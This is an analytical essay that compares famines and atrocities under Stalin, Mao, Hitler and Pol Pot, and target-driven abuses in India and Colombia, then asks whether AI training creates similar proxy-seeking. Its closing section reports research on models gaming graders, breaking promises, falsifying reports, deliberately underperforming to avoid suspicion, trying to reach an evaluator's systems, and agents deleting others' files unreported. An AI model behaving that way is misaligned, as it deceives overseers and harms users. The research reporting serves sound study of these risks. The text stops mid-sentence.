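The Soviet loans of 1933 are harder to judge. The economist Michael Ellman has argued that Stalin deliberately used starvation against the peasants. Davies and Wheatcroft reply that the quota cuts and loans show a government trying, though not hard enough, to limit the famine. They also quote a 2003 letter in which Robert Conquest said he did not believe Stalin had purposely inflicted the famine. Conquest thought Stalin could have prevented it but put "Soviet interest" ahead of feeding the starving.

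The loans are good evidence that the government did not plan to starve as many peasants as possible. They are weaker evidence that it cared about peasants' lives, because it lent almost four times as much seed as food and directed most of the food to people who could sow the next crop. Conquest's later view fits this pattern well.

China after 1960 came closest to a real change of priorities. The state kept buying foreign grain after the famine and did not go back to taking 40 percent of the crop. But Mao ended household farming as soon as the food supply began to improve, even though it had helped feed people in the province that suffered most. He accepted that the state had to leave peasants enough to eat, but he still would not let them decide how to farm.

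## Did these regimes really pursue a single objective?

Stalin lent seed to hungry regions in 1933, and Mao's government began buying grain abroad in 1961. Neither ruler was simply trying to collect as much grain as possible every year. The table applies the three tests for a counterexample to each case, with one test per column.

| Case | Gave up other things it valued? | Carried on after the target defeated its purpose? | Could have acted otherwise? |
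|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet grain collection, 1931–33 | Partly, but it also gave up grain to control the peasants | Yes, until the spring of 1933 | Yes, it had grain to export |
| Great Terror, 1937–38 | Yes, including army officers and managers | Yes, if the purpose was to remove real enemies | Yes, Stalin ended it by decree |
| Great Leap Forward, 1958–60 | Not knowingly at first, but yes after Lushan | Yes | Yes, state granaries held 16.5 million tons |
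| Murder of the Jews, 1941–45 | Some skilled labour, but very few trains | Does not apply, because killing was the purpose | Yes, Hitler had halted the gassing of disabled people |
| Cambodian rice target, 1976–78 | No, it gave up rice to hunt for enemies | Yes | Partly, it could have let people fish and grow food |
| Tanzanian villages, 1973–76 | Partly, but it spared some coffee-growing districts | Yes, until most people were in villages | Yes, for the same reason |

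### What was the Soviet grain for?

Grain collection served the towns, the export trade and the state's reserves, and it also gave the party control over peasants it distrusted. Most of the time these aims called for the same action, which was to take more grain, so the policy looked as if it had one goal. Decisions in which the aims conflicted show that it had several:

- By exiling kulaks, many of them good farmers, the government accepted smaller harvests to break resistance.
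- In March 1930 Stalin gave up some control over the peasants to protect the spring sowing.
- In the winter of 1932–33 officials stopped manufactured goods from reaching blacklisted villages. This produced no grain directly, but it punished disobedience.
- The seed loans of 1933 reduced the state's stocks but made the next crop possible.

In *Stalin and Our Times* (2005), the economic historian Mark Harrison adds that Stalin closely monitored workers' living standards while he built up industry and the army. In Harrison's words, Stalin chose "guns, machinery, and a little butter for the workers", although farmers sometimes starved.

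Stalin was therefore weighing several aims against one another. This did little to protect the peasants, because most of the aims required their grain and none included much concern for their lives.

### Four ways to look single-minded

A regime can seem to have one objective for at least four reasons, and each should leave different evidence:

- *The leader maximised one end.* He should keep paying for it with other things he values, even when he has accurate information.
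- *The state maximised a proxy target.* Its leaders should change course once they learn that the measure is misleading. Mao took sparrows off his list of pests after scientists reported what the birds ate.
- *The leader's real objective was to keep power.* He should relent when a policy endangers him, but not merely because it kills people. Stalin's retreat in 1930 fits this well.
- *Each official wanted safety and promotion.* Officials' behaviour should then depend on what they personally stood to gain. In China, the provincial leaders closest to promotion collected the most excess grain.

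These explanations can all be true of the same regime. Kershaw lists generals who wanted a modern army, technical experts who wanted influence, and conservatives who disliked the Nazis but feared communists more. All of them helped Hitler pursue goals that many of them did not share. Together, their efforts resembled the pursuit of a single objective because his wishes determined which proposals succeeded.

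### Stalin's limited aims and Hitler's unlimited ones

Kershaw argues that the two dictators had different kinds of aims. Stalin wanted to rapidly industrialise a backward country and build socialism there. His methods were barbarous, but his goals were limited, and the government could ease off. It returned to more conservative social policies in the mid-1930s, and the Soviet system settled down after Stalin died.

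Hitler wanted to redeem Germany through racial purity and a racial empire. Kershaw considers this vision impossible to fulfil, so no conquest could have led the regime to stop. The killing of Jews in occupied Poland slowed when few remained alive, but the wider racial programme had no such end point. By May 1942, Arthur Greiser was already proposing to kill Poles who had tuberculosis.

A regime can have an open-ended aim without having decided how to pursue it. In Yad Vashem's *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, Mommsen says that the Nazis agreed on getting rid of the Jews but had no clear plan until 1941, and that whether to kill them or force them to emigrate was a separate question.

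The contrast oversimplifies the Soviet case. Stalin began the mass operations after the supposed retreat of the mid-1930s, and Kershaw admitted that his grasp of Soviet research was imperfect. The Nazi regime lasted only twelve years and lost its war, so nobody saw what it would have done after a victory. Kershaw answers that the war was essential to Nazism, not an accident. That is convincing about Hitler, but less so about a possible successor.

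Kershaw also thinks Hitler was more secure than Stalin, who could face a challenge from inside his own party. Hitler reportedly thought Stalin must be mad to carry out his purges. If Kershaw is right, the wish to keep power explains much more of Stalin's violence than of Hitler's.

### Was Stalin a rational ruler?

Harrison's *The Dictator and Defense* develops this explanation into a model in which Stalin wants to stay in power and faces enemies abroad and possible enemies at home. The two groups encourage each other, because an invader hopes for help from discontented citizens and those citizens hope for an invasion. Stalin can use arms, which work better against foreign enemies, and repression, which works better against domestic ones, but each also helps a little against the other group. He can increase repression within weeks, whereas rearmament takes years.

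Suppose, with invented numbers, that security against invasion equals arms plus a fifth of repression, and security against revolt equals repression plus a fifth of arms. Stalin needs 12 units of each kind of security. Then the foreign threat suddenly grows, and he needs 18 against invasion and 13.2 against revolt.

| | Arms | Repression | Security against invasion | Security against revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
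| Before the threat grows | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Before new arms are ready | 10 | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| After rearmament | 16 | 10 | 18 | 13.2 |

Preventing a revolt would have required repression of only 11.2. The other 28.8, which Harrison calls excess repression, makes up for weapons the factories have not yet built. Once the weapons arrive, repression can return to its old level.

Harrison thinks this happened in 1937–38. Germany and Japan were becoming more dangerous, political sentences rose sharply and then fell, and defence spending grew from 8.7 percent of estimated wage incomes in 1937 to 18.1 percent in 1940. He sees the pattern again after the German invasion, since 1942 had more political executions than any year outside the Great Terror.

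The timing fits only roughly. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938, but defence spending that year was only 9.7 percent of wage incomes, so most of the increase came later. Weapons purchases did rise by 56 percent in 1938, which helps Harrison's case. The model treats repression as a substitute for military strength, but Stalin's repression also killed many of the army's commanders.

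A broader objection is that this kind of theory can fit anything a dictator does, so it gives little idea of what he will do next. Stalin's policy changes can be explained as responses to threats. Harrison's earlier essay suggests that when Stalin stuck to a damaging policy, such as his grain policy in the early 1930s, he was protecting his reputation for never giving way. Even erratic decisions can be rational, because an unpredictable ruler is harder for subordinates to manipulate.

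Harrison replies that his defence model can be tested, because it predicts that repression will jump after an unexpected foreign threat and fall as arms build up. He concedes that clear parallels to the Great Terror are rare, but he offers several possible ones. In 424 BC, for instance, after surprise attacks by Athens, the Spartans secretly killed 2,000 of their slaves for fear of a revolt. The argument about reputation is harder to test, since it doesn't predict when a ruler will care more about looking firm than about getting grain.

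Even if Harrison is right that Stalin's objective was to keep power, that objective was broad. It required him to pay attention to workers' wages, the army, foreign governments and his own officials. Harrison suggests that even industrialisation may have been a way to keep power.

### Did the Holocaust take priority over the war?

If Germany deprived its own army of trains and workers to kill Jews, that would be strong evidence that it sacrificed other aims to a single end. Yaron Pasher argues that it did so with trains in *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht*, which the historian Peter Hayes (2015) reviewed. Pasher links the German defeats at Moscow in 1941, Stalingrad in 1942–43, Kursk in 1943 and Normandy in 1944 to deportations at about the same time. He claims that diverting locomotives and wagons left the army decisively short of troops and supplies each time.

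Writing on HistoryNet in 2012, the military historian Robert Citino found a similar argument persuasive. He pointed out that Germany deported Hungary's Jews in 1944 while its armies were in crisis in both east and west. But he accepted that it would never be easy to prove that Germany lost a particular battle because railway wagons had been used for deportations.

Figures in Hayes (2016), *¿Fue moderno el Holocausto?*, make it unlikely that the deportations had a decisive effect on German rail transport. About 2,000 trains took more than three million people to the camps over 33 months, or about two trains a day. The German railways ran 30,000 trains a day in 1941 and 1942, so roughly one in 15,000 was a deportation train.

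Stone estimated that at the peak in 1942, the Nazis murdered 14,700 Jews a day. Even then, moving all of them by rail would have taken about ten trains a day, or one train in 3,000, at Hayes's average of about 1,500 people per train. The actual number of trains was probably lower, because the killers shot many victims near their homes and brought others to the camps on foot or by truck.

Hayes adds that deportation trains usually had the lowest priority and used worn-out equipment. The exception was Hungary, where the SS deported 440,000 people in two months. Those transports got priority, but Hayes says their main purpose was to find 100,000 workers for underground factories. The deportations took 155 trains, never more than six a day.

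National totals can't rule out local harm, since losing a few trains could badly hurt an army supplied by one overloaded line. Pasher's case depends on showing that specific deportations held up specific supplies. Hayes's figures also don't prove that the regime put the war first. Killing required so few trains that the regime seldom had to choose between killing and the war, and Bełżec and Sobibór never needed more than about twenty German staff each.

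German officials faced a harder choice when killing Jews meant losing skilled workers. In December 1941 the high command received an armaments report, reproduced by Yad Vashem (1941), that Jews did almost all the skilled trade work in Ukraine. That month Hinrich Lohse, who ran the occupied Baltic region, passed on an army complaint that the killings had taken irreplaceable workers from arms plants. In *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers*, he asked "most emphatically" for the killing of such workers to stop.

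By the autumn of 1942 the army was making the same complaint in the General Government. According to the memorandum in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production*, 22,000 of the 22,700 people repairing uniforms in private firms were Jews. All harness production in the General Government and Ukraine depended on metal parts from one firm with 168 Jewish workers. The memorandum warned that removing Jews immediately would reduce arms production by 25 to 100 percent.

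*The “Final Solution” in Riga* describes how the commander, Kurt von Gienanth, asked to keep Polish workers as replacements or to withdraw the Jews gradually. In 1942 Himmler, as quoted in *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust*, dismissed the tailors, furriers and shoemakers as "so-called armament workers" and ordered the SS to put them in concentration camps. But he guaranteed that the army would still get its deliveries.

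Gienanth had reason to exaggerate, and Himmler never said that killing Jews mattered more than supplying soldiers. Still, Himmler risked a serious loss of production while the army was fighting at Stalingrad. This is better evidence than the trains that the regime would sacrifice military needs to kill Jews, although Lohse's request shows that some officials wanted to put the war first.

The historian Gerhard Weinberg rejects the idea that winning the war and exterminating the Jews were rival aims. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports his view that the extermination was the Nazis' purpose in fighting the war. That may be true of Hitler, but he also wanted an empire, and he could not win one without an army. The regime would give up useful workers to continue the killing, but it would not give up everything, so the claim that the Holocaust always came first is too strong.

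### Which cases are good examples?

The Great Leap Forward is the best large example of maximising a proxy target, in this case reported harvests. It is a weaker example of a leader pursuing a single goal, because Mao wanted steel, grain and political loyalty together. The sparrow campaign is a smaller but cleaner case because its target was so narrow.

The Soviet execution limits are only a partial example, because the police also killed huge numbers of people in the national operations, which had no such limits.

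Tanzania's village count was a proxy too, but the government's need for revenue kept it from applying the policy everywhere.

The Soviet famine and Democratic Kampuchea are poor examples of a single objective. Both governments damaged farming to control people or find enemies. Pol Pot's ban on foraging is especially strong evidence of this, because letting people catch fish would have kept rice workers alive without using any of the state's rice.

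Nazi Germany is the closest case to a leader pursuing a goal without limit, but that goal was racial domination, and the murder of the Jews was part of it. It therefore should not count as an example of a harmless goal that went wrong.

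## Which conditions made the disasters possible?

Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot wanted different things, but their governments had much in common. A leader or small group held almost all the power and believed in a doctrine that promised to remake society. Officials who objected usually risked punishment, while those who did more than the leaders asked could win promotion. Most of the victims could not leave. Other governments have shared some of these features without killing millions, and comparing them with these four gives some idea of which features mattered.

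### Do elections and a free press prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen holds that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy" (quoted in Our World in Data's *Famines*, 2013). According to Massing's *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (2003), elected governments have strong reasons to prevent famine because they have to win votes and face public criticism. Newspapers also report where people are going hungry. A free press would therefore help both when leaders don't know about a famine and when they know but don't care enough to act.

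A famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of a country's people, so its victims can't vote a government out by themselves. Sen discusses this problem on OUPblog and describes democracy as government through open public discussion. That discussion has to persuade voters who are not hungry.

He supports the claim with two comparisons, which ThePrint sets out. The first is between India before and after independence. Famines were common under British rule, and the last big one killed about 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, four years before the British left. The second is between India and China, which was also independent and did better than India in many ways, but had no opposition parties or free newspapers to raise the alarm in 1959.

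The Bengal famine also shows that publicity can push a government to act even without elections. The British authorities controlled the press until Ian Stephens, the editor of *The Statesman* in Calcutta, began to report graphically on the starvation. The authorities eventually stopped exporting food and provided free meals, Daily Maverick reports.

In *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen says that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan made sensible decisions, while those in North Korea and Cambodia did not. He doesn't claim that every dictatorship will cause a famine, but people without a vote have to hope for a good ruler. He also doesn't think that democracy ends hunger, and told Prospect that India did very badly on measures of undernourishment. Famine is easy to turn into a political issue, but constant, mild undernourishment among children seldom makes the news.

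### Exceptions to Sen's rule

Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that the Indian state of Bihar had a famine in 1966–67 despite elections and a free press. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argue that the government failed to act because the people affected were few and lacked political influence.

In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, Alex de Waal compared famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. Among the countries he examined most closely, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except one in southern Sudan in 1988. Most of the exceptions struck minorities or happened where the state could do very little.

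World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 famines:

| Type of government | Famines |
|---|---|
| No meaningful elections | 13 |
| Elections, but not free ones | 8 |
| Competitive elections, weaker institutions | 1 (Nigeria, 2016) |
| Liberal democracy | 0 |

The absence of famines in Africa's liberal democracies is weak evidence, because there have been few such democracies. The 22 famines happened over about 2,500 country-years (one country for one year). If liberal democracies made up 5 percent of that, or 125 country-years, they would have had about one famine at the average rate, and a one-in-three chance of having none by luck alone. War also matters, since 17 of the 22 famines happened during conflicts.

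Poverty could also explain part of the pattern. Our World in Data finds that most countries with famines had average incomes below half of Britain's at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and countries that poor are rarely stable democracies. India is the best evidence against this explanation, because it was still very poor when its large famines stopped.

Sen's claim also depends on what counts as a "functioning" democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe, where the government harassed journalists but newspapers would still have reported a famine. If a democracy stops counting as functioning whenever its people starve, the claim can't be wrong. A safer version is that no country with competitive elections and a free press has had a famine close to the scale of China's.

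### Is fanatical belief the main cause?

David Althaus and co-authors give more weight to belief in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They argue that fanatics create dictatorships more often than dictatorships create fanatics, and they define fanaticism by three traits:

- *Dogmatic certainty* is complete trust in a book, leader or party. The Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes.
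- *Manichean tribalism* is the belief that one's own good side is fighting an evil enemy.
- *Unconstrained violence* is a willingness to use any means for the cause.

The essay lists 116 episodes of deliberate mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. The essay classes fanaticism as a major cause of eight of those ten episodes. The other two are the First World War and the rule of King Leopold II of Belgium over the Congo, which he ran for profit.

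They also sorted the larger episodes, which total 253 million deaths, by type of government. Totalitarian states, which try to control almost all of life, account for 60 percent of the deaths. Authoritarian states, which leave people some private freedom, account for 30 percent, and democracies for less than 3 percent.

*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) found that all three were associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, religion more strongly than ethnicity.

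Althaus and co-authors leave out famines that they judge accidental, including those that killed about 30 million people in the Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India. They reason that deliberate killing is better evidence of what people want, and so of what they will do in future. The table adds these famines back. It counts the Chinese famine as the work of a fanatical, totalitarian government and the Indian famines as occurring under a government that was neither.

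| Deaths included | Total (million) | Due to fanatics | Under totalitarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate killing only | 253 | 69% | 60% |
| Plus the Great Leap Forward | 283 | 72% | 65% |
| Plus British India (27.5 million) | 310.5 | 66% | 59% |

The main result therefore holds. The share for democracies changes much more, from under 3 percent to as much as 11 percent, if Britain counts as a democracy in those years.

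The exclusion matters more for what the data can explain, because it removes the Great Leap Forward, the clearest large case of officials pursuing a misleading target. The line between deliberate and accidental is also hard to draw. The essay includes the famine in Ukraine as partly deliberate, but both the Soviet and Chinese governments kept collecting grain after hearing that villagers were starving.

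There is also a risk of calling a belief fanatical because of the deaths that followed. In the discussion of the essay, an Indonesian sociologist pointed to Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people and was supported by Western governments. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely responsible. That may be right, but if communism and anti-communism both count as fanatical whenever their supporters commit a massacre, the theory becomes hard to test.

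### Collectivising without a famine

Communist governments offer a better test, because many of them had similar beliefs and farm policies. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Romania had collectivised most of their farmland by the early 1960s, and none had a mass famine as a result. Czechoslovakia and East Germany are weak tests because they were industrial, but Bulgaria and Romania were still largely agricultural.

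The Soviet Union and China kept collective farms for decades after their famines. China had no famine after 1961, although the same party stayed in power, under the same leader until 1976. The state had begun to take less of the harvest and to buy grain abroad. Communist belief and collective farms were therefore not enough to cause a famine. The leaders also had to keep taking food that the villages could not spare.

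### Does power matter more than belief?

Another reader of the essay on fanaticism argued that the main danger is an imbalance of power. The Mongols tolerated many religions, but they killed huge numbers of people because they had a better way of fighting. European colonisers would have defeated much weaker peoples whatever the colonisers believed. On this view, the best protection is to give people enough power to fight back, because even a kind ruler's values can change.

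A reply in the same discussion pointed out that wars are more likely between equals, and that the United States was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015 without behaving like the Mongols. The outcome depended on the values of whoever held the power.

The imbalance of power between states and their peasants helps explain why nobody stopped the few states that killed millions. It can't by itself explain why they did it, because almost every modern state is much stronger than its peasants. Leopold's Congo suggests that profit can be a sufficient motive for rulers with enough power over people to kill on a huge scale, even without a fanatical doctrine.

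### India's sterilisation targets

India suspended many of its democratic protections for 21 months. In June 1975 a court convicted the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of electoral malpractice, and she declared a national emergency. Her government jailed opponents without trial. In April 1976 it began a drive to slow population growth by sterilising people, mostly men.

India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives the targets and results for every state. These are the national figures and five examples for 1976–77:

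| | Target | Sterilisations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 31,000 | 15,794 | 51% |

*Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how officials reached such numbers. The central government linked aid to the states' results, and districts competed with one another. State governments could withhold teachers' pay until they were sterilised or met a quota. People needed sterilisation certificates to get housing, irrigation or ration cards, and police sometimes used force. The prime minister's son, Sanjay Gandhi, toured the districts to demand more. According to The Luminary, the central government sent letters praising officials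 who had beaten their targets and encouraging them to continue.

The campaign targeted sterilisations as a proxy for fewer births, but Singh and Vincent found no evidence that it reduced fertility. Officials could have raised their totals by sterilising men who were unlikely to have more children. An official inquiry received 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised, and reports of 1,774 deaths.

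The campaign lasted about ten months. Gandhi called an election in 1977, voters removed her, and the next government did not resume the campaign. India's government had punished dissent, its officials had competed with one another, and its target had been misleading, but its leaders could still lose elections.

Those elections did not end the use of targets. In 2014 more than a dozen women died after operations at a sterilisation camp in Chhattisgarh, and Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* reports that officials were still trying to meet "expected levels of achievement".

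### Colombia's body counts

In Colombia, a government with regular elections and critical newspapers rewarded soldiers for killing left-wing guerrillas. The rewards included bonuses and extra holiday, according to MercoPress' *Investigation into Colombian forces extrajudicial killings of 6,402 civilians* (2021). Some soldiers kidnapped and murdered civilians, then reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. MercoPress reports 6,402 victims for 2002–08, and a special tribunal has since counted 7,837 between 1990 and 2016, according to Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military*. The killings therefore began before President Álvaro Uribe strengthened the rewards in 2003, but they became much more common afterwards.

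Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, explain this with a model in which an officer can produce a body count honestly or dishonestly. In simplified form, killing a civilian pays if

*reward > effort + (chance of punishment × penalty)*

Suppose the officer values the reward at 10 and counts the effort as a loss of 1 and the penalty as a loss of 100. The officer expects to gain from murder if the chance of punishment is below 9 percent. If the government doubles the reward, that threshold rises to 19 percent, so courts must punish murder more reliably to deter it.

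The pattern across Colombia's municipalities fits the model. These murders increased more where courts were weak and where colonels commanded more of the brigades. Promotion from colonel to general is difficult, so colonels had more to gain than generals, much like the provincial leaders in China who were closest to promotion. Courts also deteriorated in places with many colonels, and security did not noticeably improve. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some other change in the same places could explain the pattern.

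The soldiers who had to meet the target also decided who counted as a guerrilla. Soviet interrogators could likewise produce both the suspect and the confession. American officers in Vietnam needed high body counts for promotion too, and some soldiers treated any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy fighter.

The murders began to decline after newspapers and broadcasters exposed them in 2008. Publicity made the practice much harder to continue, although elections and a free press had not prevented thousands of deaths.

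### Which conditions look necessary?

The table compares the main cases with Bengal, India and Colombia. Many of the answers are matters of degree.

| Case | Could victims vote the leaders out? | Could officials object safely? | Could victims escape or refuse? | Did leaders treat victims as enemies? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet famine | No | No | Rarely | Often | 5.5–8.7 million |
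| Great Terror | No | No | Rarely | Yes | 0.7–1.2 million |
| Great Leap Forward | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | 15–45 million |
| Murder of the Jews | No | Often | Rarely | Yes | 5–6 million |
| Democratic Kampuchea | No | No | Rarely | Often | 1.5–2 million |
| Bengal, 1943 | No | Mostly | Rarely | No | About 3 million |
| Tanzanian villages | No | Partly | Often | No | No mass mortality |
| Indian sterilisation | Yes, in 1977 | Partly | Sometimes | No | 1,774 reported |
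| Colombian body counts | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No, soldiers mislabelled them | At least 6,402 |

In every case with hundreds of thousands of deaths or more, the victims had no way to remove the people responsible. This can happen even under an elected government, such as Britain's in 1943, which Bengalis could not vote for. The exceptions to Sen's rule are similar, since the people who starved in Bihar and north-eastern Nigeria had votes but little influence. Tanzania shows that being unable to remove leaders is not enough by itself to cause deaths on this scale.

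The victims in the deadliest cases also had no practical way to escape or protect themselves. Tanzanians often could do so, whereas people in Bengal could travel but could not afford food. These two conditions resemble the last two of Scott's four conditions, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist.

Punishing dissent probably made most of the disasters worse, especially in China, where it hid the shortage. But disasters also happened where some dissent was tolerated. German officials could request an end to the killing of skilled Jewish workers without being imprisoned, and the genocide continued. In Tanzania, India and Colombia, officials also competed to please their superiors, so such competition can do harm under many kinds of government. The harm was smaller where people could avoid the policy or someone could stop it.

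Ideology seems necessary for a genocide like the Nazis', because few other motives would lead a government to hunt down a whole people. Famines can happen without it, as in Bengal, but in the Soviet Union and Cambodia ideology made famine worse because leaders blamed the hunger on enemies.

These conclusions rest on very little evidence. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and the nine cases show only about six of them. Four of the cases come from communist governments, including two from the same government, and China and Cambodia borrowed from earlier communist campaigns, so these four are not independent tests. The conclusion about voting is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample would be enough. Historians have not found a famine that killed millions of people who could have voted out the government responsible.

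## Do AI systems share those conditions?

Developers train AI models to score well on narrow tests, and some models cheat to raise their scores and don't report it. These models resemble officials with a quota. But no AI system controls a country's food or police, and people can stop using one that harms them, so the conditions that made the worst campaigns deadly are missing for now.

A model may be like an official in one of these past regimes, working towards a target set by someone else. Or a future AI system may be like a ruler, with its own aims and nobody able to remove it. Almost all the experiments are on models in the official's position, and the fear of fanatical or permanent AI rule rests mainly on argument.

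### Does training give models a narrow target?

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, such as code that works.

A model can do well in this process because it has learned to write good code, or through reward-seeking, which means aiming at what the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards good code, both kinds of model behave the same way, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

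Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run, without safety training:

1. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In these documents, the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite.
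2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task. A model that serves its developers should do what the leaders want in both cases, whereas a reward-seeking model should do what the grader rewards.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

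| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly kept the promise only after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, a position close to that of a Chinese county official in 1959.

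They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. A rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, so they compared results on a scale that allows for this:

*gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))*

Here p is how often a behaviour appears when the grader rewards it, and q is how often it appears when the grader rewards the opposite. For the promises in the table, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. The model's preferences among those other authorities changed comparatively little.

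This is good evidence about one training run, mostly on short tasks, though the rise was clear in only two of the four main coding tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and need not give a model any interest in reward itself. The Olmo result fits his view better than the o3 result does, but two models are too few to show which result is more typical.

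The late version of o3 behaved rather like the German officials who tried to guess what Hitler would welcome. Hitler usually approved the harsher proposal, but OpenAI's leaders, in the invented documents, wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Developers who find that a grader rewards something they don't want have good reason to fix it.

### Why might reward-seeking spread?

A trait can become more common during training even if nobody rewards it, provided that it tends to accompany behaviour that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

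*change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success*

Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time while the others succeed 40 percent of the time. The covariance between such reasoning and success is 0.05, and average success is 0.5. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the share that includes such reasoning rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. After two more rounds it is 77 percent.

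In the paper's simulation, traits correlated with good actions spread and traits correlated with bad ones declined, although the reward formula did not include those traits.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. For example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 rounds of practice if there are ten kinds, but only 10 if there are a hundred. Thinking about what the grader will reward may help with every kind of task, so it gets 1,000 rounds in both cases.

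If this prediction is right, it matters a good deal, because companies train models on many kinds of task so that they can do many kinds of work. So far the prediction rests on a toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help researchers test such predictions.

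Selection worked similarly on Mao's officials when the party promoted enthusiasts over cautious leaders. But the Price equation also implies that reward-seeking should become rarer if graders are hard to fool and thinking about them wastes effort.

### Do models send false reports?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files, as well as write answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished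 without filing a report.

The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and a 2026 InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
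| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so training a capable model does not have to produce frequent cheating. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8 percent of tasks, an agent has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

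Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in exercises where models have to break into simulated computer systems under set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models tried neither more nor less often. AISI thinks training methods matter more than capability, but it warns that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

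AISI had set up one exercise incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually tried to get into AISI's own systems by running code on an outside internet service. It failed and did no damage. Cambodian officials were in a similar position when they were given a rice target they could not meet.

When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Højmark and colleagues mention a clearer case of concealment reported by Anthropic. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

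False reports also reach people outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and also used some form of deception. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are, because it leaves out the tasks that went well.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work:

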